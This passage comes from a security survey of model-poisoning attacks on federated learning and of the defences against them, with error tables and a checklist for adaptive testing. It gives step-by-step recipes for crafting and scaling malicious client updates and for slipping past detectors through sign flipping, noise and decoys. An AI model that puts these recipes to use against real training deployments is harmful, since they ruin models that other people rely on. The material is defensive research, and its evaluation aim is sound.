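Xie, Fang and Gong designed PoisonedFL to avoid a problem with directed deviation, whose signs change so often late in training that the malicious updates cancel one another. They found that MPAF has this problem throughout training, with more than 35% of its signs changing in every round. MPAF reverses the direction in which it pushes a parameter whenever the parameter passes its value in the random model.

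A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the attack. Suppose a sixth of the clients are malicious and honest values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Under trimmed mean, the attacker can then shift a parameter by at most about 0.35σ per round. Over 1,500 rounds, shifts of that size in a constant direction would add up to 525σ if nothing opposed them. If the direction instead had a 40% chance of reversing each round, they would typically add up to only about 17σ.

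PoisonedFL therefore fixes the signs before the attack starts. The attacker draws a vector s with d entries, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If F₁, …, F_T are the server's aggregates over T rounds, the attacker wants to

maximise ‖F₁ + … + F_T‖

subject to: sign(F₁ + … + F_T) = s

Solving this would require knowing future updates, so in each round the attacker aims for the longest aggregate whose signs match s.

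The attacker picks a random direction unrelated to the learning task and relies on the fact that a trained network becomes useless when its parameters move far enough that way. The choice of direction hardly matters. With six sign vectors on CIFAR-10, the error was 88–90% under FLTrust and 81–87% under FLAME. Honest clients oppose the movement only where it raises their loss, and moving in a random direction among a million parameters probably raises it very little at first.

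A consistent direction alone does not make an attack effective. LIE also pushes the model in nearly the same direction every round, but in the same tests it raised the CIFAR-10 error under trimmed mean by only half a percentage point. A LIE update is the honest average plus a small shift, here 0.74σ, whereas a PoisonedFL update contains no honest progress and can be much longer than the server's last step.

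### Setting the size from the global model

Each fake client sends

u = λ(v ⊙ s)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector v has length 1 and no negative entries, so it sets the relative sizes of the changes to different parameters, while λ sets the length of the whole update. The attacker finds both as follows:

1. It subtracts the previous global model from the current one, which gives the server's last aggregate.
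2. It rescales its own last update to the length of that aggregate and subtracts it, as a rough way to isolate what the honest clients contributed.
3. It takes the absolute value of each entry and rescales the result to length 1. This is v.
4. It sets λ to c times the length of the last aggregate, where c starts at 8.

Suppose s = (+1, −1), the fake clients last sent (3, −4), and the global model moved by (0.5, 0). The rescaled malicious update is (0.3, −0.4), and subtracting it from the global model's movement leaves (0.2, 0.4). Then v is (0.45, 0.89), λ is 8 × 0.5 = 4, and the fake clients send (1.79, −3.58).

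An update eight times as long as the server's last step would not necessarily look unusual. If honest updates were pure noise, a single one would be about eleven times as long as the average of 120 of them.

The attack can also amplify itself. If a sixth of the clients are fake and the server takes the plain mean, the fake clients contribute a step 8/6 times as long as the last aggregate. Because the next λ is proportional to this longer step, the malicious step can grow by about a third every round until the server's rule prevents it.

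### Testing whether the attack gets through

The attacker doesn't know which rule the server uses, so it tests whether its updates have an effect. It counts the global model parameters whose direction of movement over the last 50 rounds matches s. If the server had rejected every malicious update, this count X would follow a binomial distribution with d trials and success probability ½. The attacker concludes that the attack is working if the probability of a count of X or more under this distribution is at most 1%. Otherwise it multiplies c by 0.7, but never lets c fall below 0.5.

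The test is statistically sound even if the parameters move together, because the attacker drew the signs independently of one another and of honest training. It is also so sensitive that, in a model with a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is enough to pass. A pass therefore means only that some malicious influence reached the model, and the attacker may keep a value of c at which the server rejects most of its updates. On Purchase, Multi-Krum accepted an average of only 32% of the malicious updates, and FLAME accepted 44%. The attacker also can't correct a cut that went too far, because c never rises again.

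A simpler variant of the attack with a fixed scale of 100,000 worked about as well as the adaptive version against the median, trimmed mean and Norm Bound, a rule that shortens long updates before averaging them. It did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates or clients. A second variant, which gave every parameter the same magnitude, was weaker than the full attack against Multi-Krum and FLTrust.

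### Error rates under eight defences

The main tests used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was malicious. The server sampled a tenth of all clients per round. Training ran for 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives error rates in per cent, rounded to whole numbers. Each cell lists four rates in order: with no attack, under the most harmful of five attacks given every genuine update, under MPAF, and under PoisonedFL. The five attacks were directed deviation, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack, LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum. FLCert trains ten models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions on each input by vote.

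| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 2 / 7 / 3 / 75 | 35 / 45 / 35 / 90 | 11 / 17 / 12 / 74 |
| Median | 5 / 9 / 9 / 86 | 34 / 55 / 61 / 90 | 17 / 50 / 37 / 71 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 / 7 / 11 / 89 | 35 / 53 / 68 / 90 | 8 / 70 / 35 / 54 |
| Norm Bound | 2 / 7 / 31 / 90 | 35 / 63 / 90 / 90 | 8 / 21 / 26 / 71 |
| FLTrust | 3 / 13 / 3 / 89 | 35 / 47 / 34 / 89 | 21 / 65 / 23 / 67 |
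| FLAME | 3 / 4 / 3 / 89 | 38 / 43 / 37 / 80 | 12 / 22 / 12 / 28 |
| FLCert | 3 / 5 / 6 / 88 | 38 / 40 / 62 / 90 | 18 / 40 / 35 / 44 |
| FLDetector | 5 / 100 / 5 / 90 | 34 / 90 / 34 / 90 | 17 / 100 / 17 / 99 |

In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, PoisonedFL did more damage than every other attack in 32 of 40 cases. In six more, both PoisonedFL and an earlier attack made the model's error at least as high as random guessing would give, which is 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99% on Purchase.

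FLDetector classified all the fake clients as honest because their updates are consistent over time. FLCert's guarantee covers only a small number of malicious clients. Here the random division puts about 24 fake clients in each group, so the attack reaches all ten models.

Against trimmed mean on Purchase, directed deviation raised the error to 70%, compared with 54% for PoisonedFL, although PoisonedFL moved the model more than ten times as far from its starting point. Because PoisonedFL chooses its direction at random, it does little harm per unit of distance and has to move the model a long way. FLAME kept that distance to a tenth of what it was under trimmed mean, and the error stayed at 28%.

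The table reports errors of the final model. An attack that works by accumulation may leave usable models early in the run. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the best model from the run, so their measure would take those earlier models into account. The table may therefore overstate the harm to a server that tests its models and keeps old copies.

PoisonedFL also works with fewer fake clients. With one fake client for every 20 genuine ones, it broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. On Fashion-MNIST, the share of clients sampled per round made almost no difference.

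To test whether an attacker without data could run the older attacks on artificial data, Xie, Fang and Gong reconstructed training examples from the first 40 global models, in rounds without an attack. A digit classifier trained on these examples had an error of only 10% on real images. When directed deviation used local models trained on such data, the error under median aggregation on MNIST was 4.7%, the same as without an attack, compared with 8.4% when the attacker saw all the genuine models. The gap was much smaller under trimmed mean, with errors of 5.5% and 5.7% respectively.

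### Defences built against PoisonedFL

Xie, Fang and Gong tried three defences of their own. The first uses the fixed signs. The server counts how many signs change between each client's consecutive updates and sorts the clients into two clusters by this count. The server then removes the cluster with fewer changes and retrains without those clients.

This catches the original attack, whose signs never change. To evade detection, the attacker reverses each sign with a small probability in every round and gives the reversed entries a magnitude of only 0.000001, so they don't undo the attack. On CIFAR-10, reversing about 8% of the signs was enough to avoid detection entirely, and the global model still failed.

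At that rate, about 15% of a fake client's signs differ between two consecutive updates. Cosine similarity might expose the pattern better, because it gives almost no weight to the tiny reversed entries. A fake client's consecutive updates would still have a similarity of about 0.92 if the other magnitudes stayed the same.

In the second defence, the server looks for clients whose updates are unusually close to those of others, since all fake clients send the same vector. In response, the attacker adds separate random noise to each fake update. Noise 1.2 times as long as the original update defeated the detector and left the error at about 90%. Most of this noise cancels when the server combines the fake updates. It also lowers the similarity between a client's consecutive updates to about 0.41, so it would weaken the cosine check too.

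But the published results for both replies cover only the median, trimmed mean and Norm Bound. Under these rules, an overlong update puts the attacker at little disadvantage. The added noise makes each update about 1.56 times as long, which could be a greater disadvantage under Multi-Krum, where the server uses distance to decide which updates to accept.

The third defence shortens the model's total movement since the start of training to a fixed length. This lowered the error on Purchase under the median, but the error stayed high. By then more than 99% of the parameters had moved in the attacker's chosen direction, and shortening the movement doesn't change its direction.

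### XFED: no communication between malicious clients

PoisonedFL assumes that an attacker can register hundreds of fake clients, for instance by running phone emulators on a laptop. A server that verifies its clients may stop this. Xie, Fang and Gong concede that the attack is harder in cross-silo learning, where the clients are known institutions. *XFED* instead considers malware on genuine devices. Each device has its own training data but exchanges nothing with the others.

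In each round, malicious client i does the following:

1. It trains honestly and obtains its update gᵢ.
2. For each parameter, it lists all past changes in the global model and computes their median and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the changes from that median.
3. It adds 4 times the MAD to the median for each parameter, and takes the length of the resulting vector as the scale γ.
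4. It sends uᵢ = gᵢ − γ · gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖.

If a parameter's last five changes were 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, the median and the MAD are both 0.1, and the parameter's entry is 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. With two such parameters, γ is 0.71. A client whose honest update is (0.3, −0.4), of length 0.5, would send (−0.12, 0.17). The multiplier of 4 is below 5.19, a common cut-off for outliers in normally distributed data.

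The effect of this formula depends on what the clients send. *XFED* calls gᵢ an update, but formally defines it as the client's whole retrained model. If clients send model differences, the attack shortens or reverses one round of honest training. If they send whole models, it moves every parameter towards zero by the same proportion. In that case, malicious clients would push in almost the same direction without communicating, because they all start from the same global model. That direction would also change little from round to round, as in PoisonedFL.

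### XFED beside the coordinated attacks

The MNIST test used iid data and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The coordinated attacks had access to the honest updates of all compromised clients. The table gives attack impact in percentage points, based on average accuracy over the last tenth of training. Clipped-Clustering shortens long updates, groups the updates into two clusters, and averages the larger one. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another.

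| Rule | XFED | Min-Max | LIE | Directed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 81.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 | 85.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Clipped-Clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 4.6 | – |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 5.3 | – |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 11.3 | – |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | – |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 | – |

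XFED does almost as much damage against Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard and FLAME as against the plain mean, so these filters seem to have removed very few malicious updates. It broke all three with only 5% malicious clients.

XFED's advantage over the coordinated attacks nearly disappears against the older rules. On CIFAR-10, it was not the strongest attack against the median, trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. Under the median, directed deviation lowered accuracy by 34.6 points and XFED lowered it by 26.1. *XFED* suggests that the attack's updates avoid looking like outliers, which helps against filters, but that rules that treat each parameter separately can still limit them.

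The large loss under the plain mean shows that the malicious updates are not always small. If clients send model differences of similar length and direction, 20 malicious clients can outweigh 80 honest ones only when γ is more than five times the length of an honest update. This could happen late in training, because the list of past changes still includes early rounds, when the model changed faster.

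Independent devices also need to know how the global model has changed. In the larger simulations, the server sampled only 1% of clients per round, so a phone would take part about five times in 500 rounds. That is too few to build the list XFED requires, unless the server sends every global model to every client. PoisonedFL's fake clients can pool the models they receive. If the server did send every model to every client, PoisonedFL would not need communication between clients either, since the malware could include the sign vector in advance.

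FLTrust was the only defence that consistently limited XFED, with losses of 1.8 to 8.8 points across the tests. But FLTrust needs the server's clean data to be representative. On Purchase, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when one class made up 70% of the server's examples instead of 10%.

### PoisonedFL in XFED's tests

PoisonedFL was far weaker in the XFED experiments than in those by Xie, Fang and Gong. The table compares its attack impact in percentage points.

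| Rule | MNIST, original | MNIST, XFED's test | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, XFED's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 73 | 5 | 55 | 3 |
| Median | 82 | 8 | 56 | 38 |
| Trimmed mean | 87 | 14 | 55 | 51 |
| FLTrust | 85 | 7 | 54 | 6 |
| FLAME | 86 | 4 | 43 | 9 |

*XFED* attributes the difference to PoisonedFL's sensitivity to its settings and to the cross-silo set-up, with 50 to 100 clients. Shorter training is another likely cause, because PoisonedFL needs many rounds for its shifts to add up. XFED's runs lasted 275 rounds on MNIST and 255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 6,000 and 10,000 in the original tests.

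A 500-round cross-device test on Purchase gave similar results for some rules. PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 62 points under trimmed mean and 41 under Multi-Krum, but by only 4 under FLAME and FLTrust. The number of clients therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. The amount of clean data available to FLTrust can't either, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the server had 100 examples in both studies.

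## What the attacks share, where they differ and how well they were tested

PoisonedFL ruined models under nearly every defence in one set of experiments and under only a few in another, so a list of defeated rules depends heavily on how the tests were run. The table compares one attack from each of the nine cases. Its column of defeated rules uses results from the papers that introduced the attacks. The last column lists a defence that has done well against each attack in published tests, even if nobody has attacked that defence directly.

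| Attack | Direction | Condition on the update | How the attacker finds the scale | Knowledge needed | Rules defeated | Best reply so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-coordinate (2018) | A single parameter | Krum selects it | Search, running Krum locally | Rule, honest updates | Krum | Median, Bulyan |
| LIE (2019) | Standard deviation of each parameter | Enough honest values lie farther out | Formula from n and m, or a fixed value | Own clients' updates | Krum, Bulyan, trimmed mean | Client momentum |
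| Inner product manipulation (2019) | Minus the honest average | Close to the honest updates | Fixed ε, later a search | Honest average or an estimate | Krum, median | Momentum with centered clipping |
| Directed deviation (2020) | Opposite sign in each parameter | Krum selects it; none for trimmed mean and median | Halving for Krum, any extreme value otherwise | Rule, own clients' updates | Krum; in part trimmed mean and median | DnC, on iid data |
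| Tailored attacks (2021) | Best of three in rehearsal | The rule accepts the malicious copies | Search, running the rule locally | Rule, own clients' updates | All seven tested, on CIFAR-10 | DnC, on iid data |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum (2021) | One of the same three | No farther out than honest updates | Direct calculation or search | Own clients' updates | The same seven, on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet | DnC, on iid data |
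| ROP (2022) | At a right angle to honest progress | Within the clipping radius | Fixed at 1 | Last aggregate | Centered clipping | Sequential clipping |
| HIDRA (2023) | Minus the honest average, in each block | Variance below the threshold | Formula | Rule, own clients' updates | Filtering and No-Regret, in blocks | RandEigen |
| PoisonedFL (2025) | Random signs, fixed for the whole run | The global model keeps moving that way | Multiple of the server's last step | Global models only | All eight tested, on CIFAR-10 | FLAME, in some tests |

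The attacks differ most in how much the scale of the perturbation matters. An attack on Krum needs a precise scale, while the direction determines whether an attack on trimmed mean or the median succeeds. An attack made for one kind of rule can therefore be useless against the other.

### Why small deviations do so much damage

For the attacks in the first six rows, the spread among honest clients' updates determines how far the attacker can move the aggregate. The spread also matters for HIDRA and ROP, because the server has to set its threshold or radius wide enough to let honest updates through. Only PoisonedFL bases its scale on something else. The best evidence that the spread matters is that client momentum, which makes honest updates more alike, protects well against LIE.

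The evidence that high dimension helps the attacks is weaker. High dimension gives an attacker on Krum a lot of room to deviate, but LIE's condition for reversing a parameter does not contain d. A large model helps LIE only if the typical step is smaller relative to the noise. The experiments can't show whether dimension matters, because most of them changed the dataset and the network together. The exception is the tests of the tailored attacks on CIFAR-10, where VGG11, the deeper network, lost more accuracy than AlexNet under three aggregation rules and less under four.

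The evidence is clearest that the attacks depend on pushing in the same direction round after round. LIE stopped working when Özfatura and colleagues alternated its sign, and directed deviation weakens once its signs start to change.

Robust rules add to the damage when they discard honest updates. On the Purchase dataset, Zheng and colleagues tested malicious clients that sent −3 times the average update. Plain averaging kept 62.3% accuracy, while Multi-Krum fell to 26.3%. At −5 times the average, plain averaging fell to 0.4% and Multi-Krum to 14.3%. Plain averaging is therefore the better choice against the first attack, but the server's operator can't know in advance which attack the clients will use.

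### Sampling a few clients per round

In most of the experiments, every client took part in every round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tested a cross-device version, in which the server sampled ten of the 50 clients. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the tailored attack with full knowledge lowered accuracy under trimmed mean by 14.0 points with this sampling and by 45.8 points when all clients took part.

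The average malicious share is 20% in both cases, so the reason must be the variation between rounds. A sample of ten contains no malicious clients in 8% of rounds, exactly one in 27%, and three or more in 31%. Suppose the server trims two values from each end, honest values are normally distributed, and malicious ones lie 2σ below the honest mean. Then the average displacement over all rounds is about 0.4σ, roughly the same as with all 50 clients.

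The difference probably arises because the attack is weak or absent in about a third of rounds, and several such rounds in a row let the honest clients repair the model. Attack impact is calculated from the best model of the run, so a recovery lowers the measured impact even if the attack later damages the model again.

The share of malicious clients would vary less in a larger sample. On FEMNIST, the server sampled 60 of 3,400 clients, so a sample had 12 malicious clients on average and almost never had none. The tailored attack still lowered accuracy by at least 24 points under every rule. FEMNIST is also non-iid, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sample size, but it suggests that sampling protects a model mainly when the server picks very few clients at a time.

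A more basic objection is that nobody could control 20% of the clients in a large deployment. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers could compromise only a tiny fraction of clients in a production system, and that simple defences with little overhead are then enough. Sampling supports this argument, because if one client in 1,000 is malicious and the server samples 100 per round, about 90% of rounds contain no malicious client. One reply is that a test at 20% is fair because Krum and the median are meant to tolerate almost half the clients being malicious. It can be added that LIE and the tailored attack damaged Krum with only 5%, that fake clients may cost much less than compromised phones, and that two dishonest hospitals among ten already make 20%. These are good reasons to distrust the rules' guarantees and to worry about small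 federations, but they don't show that anyone could ruin a model trained on millions of verified phones.

### Many local steps

Zheng and colleagues object to the common practice of having each client send a single gradient or the result of very little training. In their experiments on Purchase and EMNIST (a set of handwritten characters), clients trained for five epochs before sending their updates, and Min-Max did little damage even to plain averaging.

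Their argument concerns the inverse unit vector. With this vector, malicious clients using Min-Max send −λḡ, where ḡ is the average of the honest updates and λ = γ/‖ḡ‖ − 1. If 20% of the clients are malicious, λ has to exceed 4 to reverse the plain mean. On Purchase, Min-Max produced λ between −1 and 2. At λ = 2, the mean still points in the direction of ḡ, at 40% of its length, and at λ = −1 the malicious clients send ḡ itself.

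Longer local training makes λ small because the honest clients' average update grows faster than the spread of their updates. If the gradient stayed constant and the noise were independent, k local steps would multiply ‖ḡ‖ by k but the spread by only √k. Each Purchase client held 500 examples and used batches of 32, which gives about 80 steps in five epochs. Under those assumptions, γ/‖ḡ‖ would shrink by a factor of about nine. The real reduction is smaller because clients reuse the same examples and their data differ.

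Results from other papers fit this explanation but don't test it directly. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each client sent the gradient of one batch, and Min-Max with 10% malicious clients lowered plain averaging's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.0% to 43.3%. In *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), clients trained on FEMNIST for one epoch, or about 20 steps. Again with 10% malicious clients, but with plain averaging applied after an imperfect filter, Min-Max lowered accuracy by about three points. The datasets and defences differ too much to attribute the whole gap to local training.

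The objection applies to many published Min-Max results, but it doesn't show that the robust rules are secure. After the same five epochs, malicious clients that sent −5ḡ reduced accuracy on Purchase from about 85% without an attack to 37.6% under the median and 52.1% under trimmed mean. The Min-Max update was too short. The objection also covers only one perturbation direction. With the inverse standard deviation, the attack's effect accumulates over rounds, so it doesn't have to reverse the average in any single round.

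### How recent defences test themselves

The 2021 tests of DnC included an attack tailored to it, which did more damage on iid data than any ready-made attack. Many later defences have faced easier tests. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed the experiments in 50 defence papers and found several questionable practices. Their case study was FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, which had worked well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but did poorly on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

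The choice of attack can mislead as much as the choice of dataset, as the results in *FedGraM* show. In this defense, the server feeds one example per class through the early layers of each client's model to extract features. It discards the 30% of models that separate the classes worst and averages the rest. On CIFAR-10, with 5–15% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed between 72% and 75% under LIE, directed deviation and Min-Max.

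*FedGraM* also tests an attack tailored to the filter, in which malicious clients train their early layers to spread all examples apart regardless of class. Accuracy fell to 22.0% on nearly iid data and 40.5% on very uneven data, whereas the ready-made attacks were tested on moderately uneven data. Adding trimmed mean after the filter raised accuracy to 72.3% and 65.8%, respectively, and *FedGraM* concludes that combining the two can preserve robustness.

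That conclusion needs another test, because the attack did not account for trimmed mean. Its training objective placed no limit on how far the malicious parameters could move from the honest ones. An attack adapted to the defense would add such a limit, or it would train the early layers honestly and alter only the last layers, which make the final decision and which the filter does not examine. Trimmed mean would still limit the shift per round, but the filter would not detect the change.

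EnCAgg was also tested against an attack designed for its rule. The server knows a few clients to be honest. It finds the two directions along which the updates vary most, groups the updates by their positions along them, and keeps the group containing honest clients. The attacker knows all this, so it keeps its updates close to the honest ones in those two directions and deviates in the others.

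| Attack | EnCAgg, 10% malicious | EnCAgg, 60% malicious | Plain averaging, 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 98.2% | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| Min-Max | 98.2% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Fitted to EnCAgg | 97.5% | 94.7% | 73.1% |

Zhang and colleagues don't name the dataset for the fitted attack, but it must be MNIST, since their CIFAR-10 model reached only 82% accuracy without an attack. CIFAR-10 would have been a harder test. Of the attacks in the table, the fitted attack did the most damage to EnCAgg, as expected.

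The attack also lacks decoys. Suppose two malicious clients send enormous decoy updates in different directions, and a third sends the honest average plus a large error at a right angle to both. If the decoys are large enough, they determine the two directions that the server examines, and the third update looks honest in those directions. EnCAgg treats isolated updates as noise but keeps them for a second round of grouping, where the decoys would determine the directions again. It discards the isolated updates only after that round, then averages the remaining updates without shortening them. By the published description, three malicious clients should therefore be enough to introduce an error of almost any size.

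FedReview, a defence by Zheng and colleagues, asks randomly chosen clients, called reviewers, to measure each update's loss on their own data and removes the updates with unusually high losses. Zheng and colleagues report, without giving figures, that it substantially limits an adaptive attack. They made the search for that attack coarser because simulating several reviewers at every step was slow, and this may have weakened the attack. An attack tailored to FedReview could also imitate PoisonedFL, whose random direction probably raises the loss very little in any one round.

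Mármol Campos and colleagues tested FLAegis only against ready-made attacks, although they refer to "adaptive optimization-based strategies" in the abstract. They assume that attackers do not know the aggregation rule. FLAegis groups clients by the similarity of their models, removes the smaller group, and then takes roughly the most common value of each parameter. Under the LIE attack, it classified every client correctly as malicious or benign, even when only 10% of clients were malicious.

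This perfect score is little evidence that FLAegis would detect harmful attacks. For five malicious clients among 50, LIE's formula gives a shift of 0.08σ in the corrected version and 0.20σ in the preprint version, and both are too small to do much harm. FLAegis probably recognised the malicious updates because they were nearly identical, which an attacker can avoid by adding noise. Too much noise would help the server in its second stage, because the malicious clients' value is more common when they agree on it. An attack fitted to this defence would search for the amount of noise that works best against both stages.

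LIE's settings are also a problem in other papers, because the size of the shift can determine which defence looks better. In the EnCAgg experiments, LIE with 10% malicious clients lowered plain averaging's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points but Krum's by only 0.2. The shift must have been large for two of 20 clients to damage the average so much, so Krum could easily have rejected it. A smaller shift might have reversed the result. With 60% malicious clients, LIE's formula for the shift gives no value, because the attacker no longer needs support from honest clients.

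*FedGraM* gives the corrected formula, which also produces a shift of about 0.08σ for 50 sampled clients, five of them malicious. Yet LIE did considerable damage under trimmed mean in the paper's tests. Readers can't compare such results unless papers state the z they used.

Two papers from September 2026 report their main results under standard attacks. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* proposes CRAFT, a defence that compresses each update and measures the resulting change. The server summarises the change in five numbers, gives less weight to clients whose numbers are unusual, and takes a weighted median. With iid data and nine of 25 clients malicious, CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and within 1.7 points of the best in the others.

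The paper argues that an attack strong enough to matter will usually change these five numbers, and that a weaker one is less likely to affect the model. LIE and ROP give reason to doubt this, since small shifts can add up. An attacker who knows the compressor can also calculate the five numbers and adjust millions of parameters until those numbers look normal. If that succeeded, the server would be relying on something close to an ordinary median, which nine malicious clients among 25 can shift by about 0.76σ when honest values are normally distributed.

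*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* simplifies FLAegis so that outsiders can check the server's work with cryptographic proofs. The server rejects updates whose direction differs too much from the average. The proofs conceal which clients the server rejected, which deprives an adaptive attacker of useful feedback. The paper reports an average accuracy loss below 4% under representative attacks.

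One optional step gives each accepted client the weight 1/(1 − c), where c is its cosine similarity to the average. When all similarities are close to 1, as they may be for whole models, 1 − c is proportional to the squared distance from the average. A malicious model half as far from the average as the honest ones therefore gets four times their weight. If 20% of the clients send such a model, they control half the total weight and shift the aggregate by about 0.25σ instead of 0.10σ. LIE produces this kind of update, so a fitted test should start with a small, constant shift. The server also restores each accepted update's original length after checking its direction, so the test should include a very long update in an honest direction unless the protocol's permitted range is narrow.

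The tests reported for *FedGraM*, EnCAgg and FLAegis also omit two existing attacks, PoisonedFL and ROP.

### What an adaptive test needs

A failed attack shows only that one attempt didn't work. Its value as evidence depends on how hard the attacker tried, so a convincing test needs at least the following:

1. The attacker knows the whole defence, including its thresholds and any rule applied after filtering. It doesn't know random choices the server has yet to make. A second test can then measure how much protection comes from hiding the honest updates.
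2. The attacker looks for whatever the defence does not measure, such as unsampled parameters, layers outside the filter or the length of an update when the server checks only direction.
3. Malicious clients may send different updates. Some can act as decoys, and others can add noise to hide that they are working together.
4. The search aims at the model's final accuracy. The farthest aggregate in one round is not always the most harmful, as tuned inner product manipulation showed against trimmed mean.
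5. At least one attack keeps a consistent direction over a long training run, and the paper reports both the best and the final accuracy.
6. The fitted attack does at least as much damage to the defence as every ready-made attack. If LIE does more, the search has missed something and needs to continue.
7. The tests include a task on which honest clients disagree considerably, and they vary the malicious share, the number of sampled clients and the amount of local training. The paper states the scale of every attack it uses.
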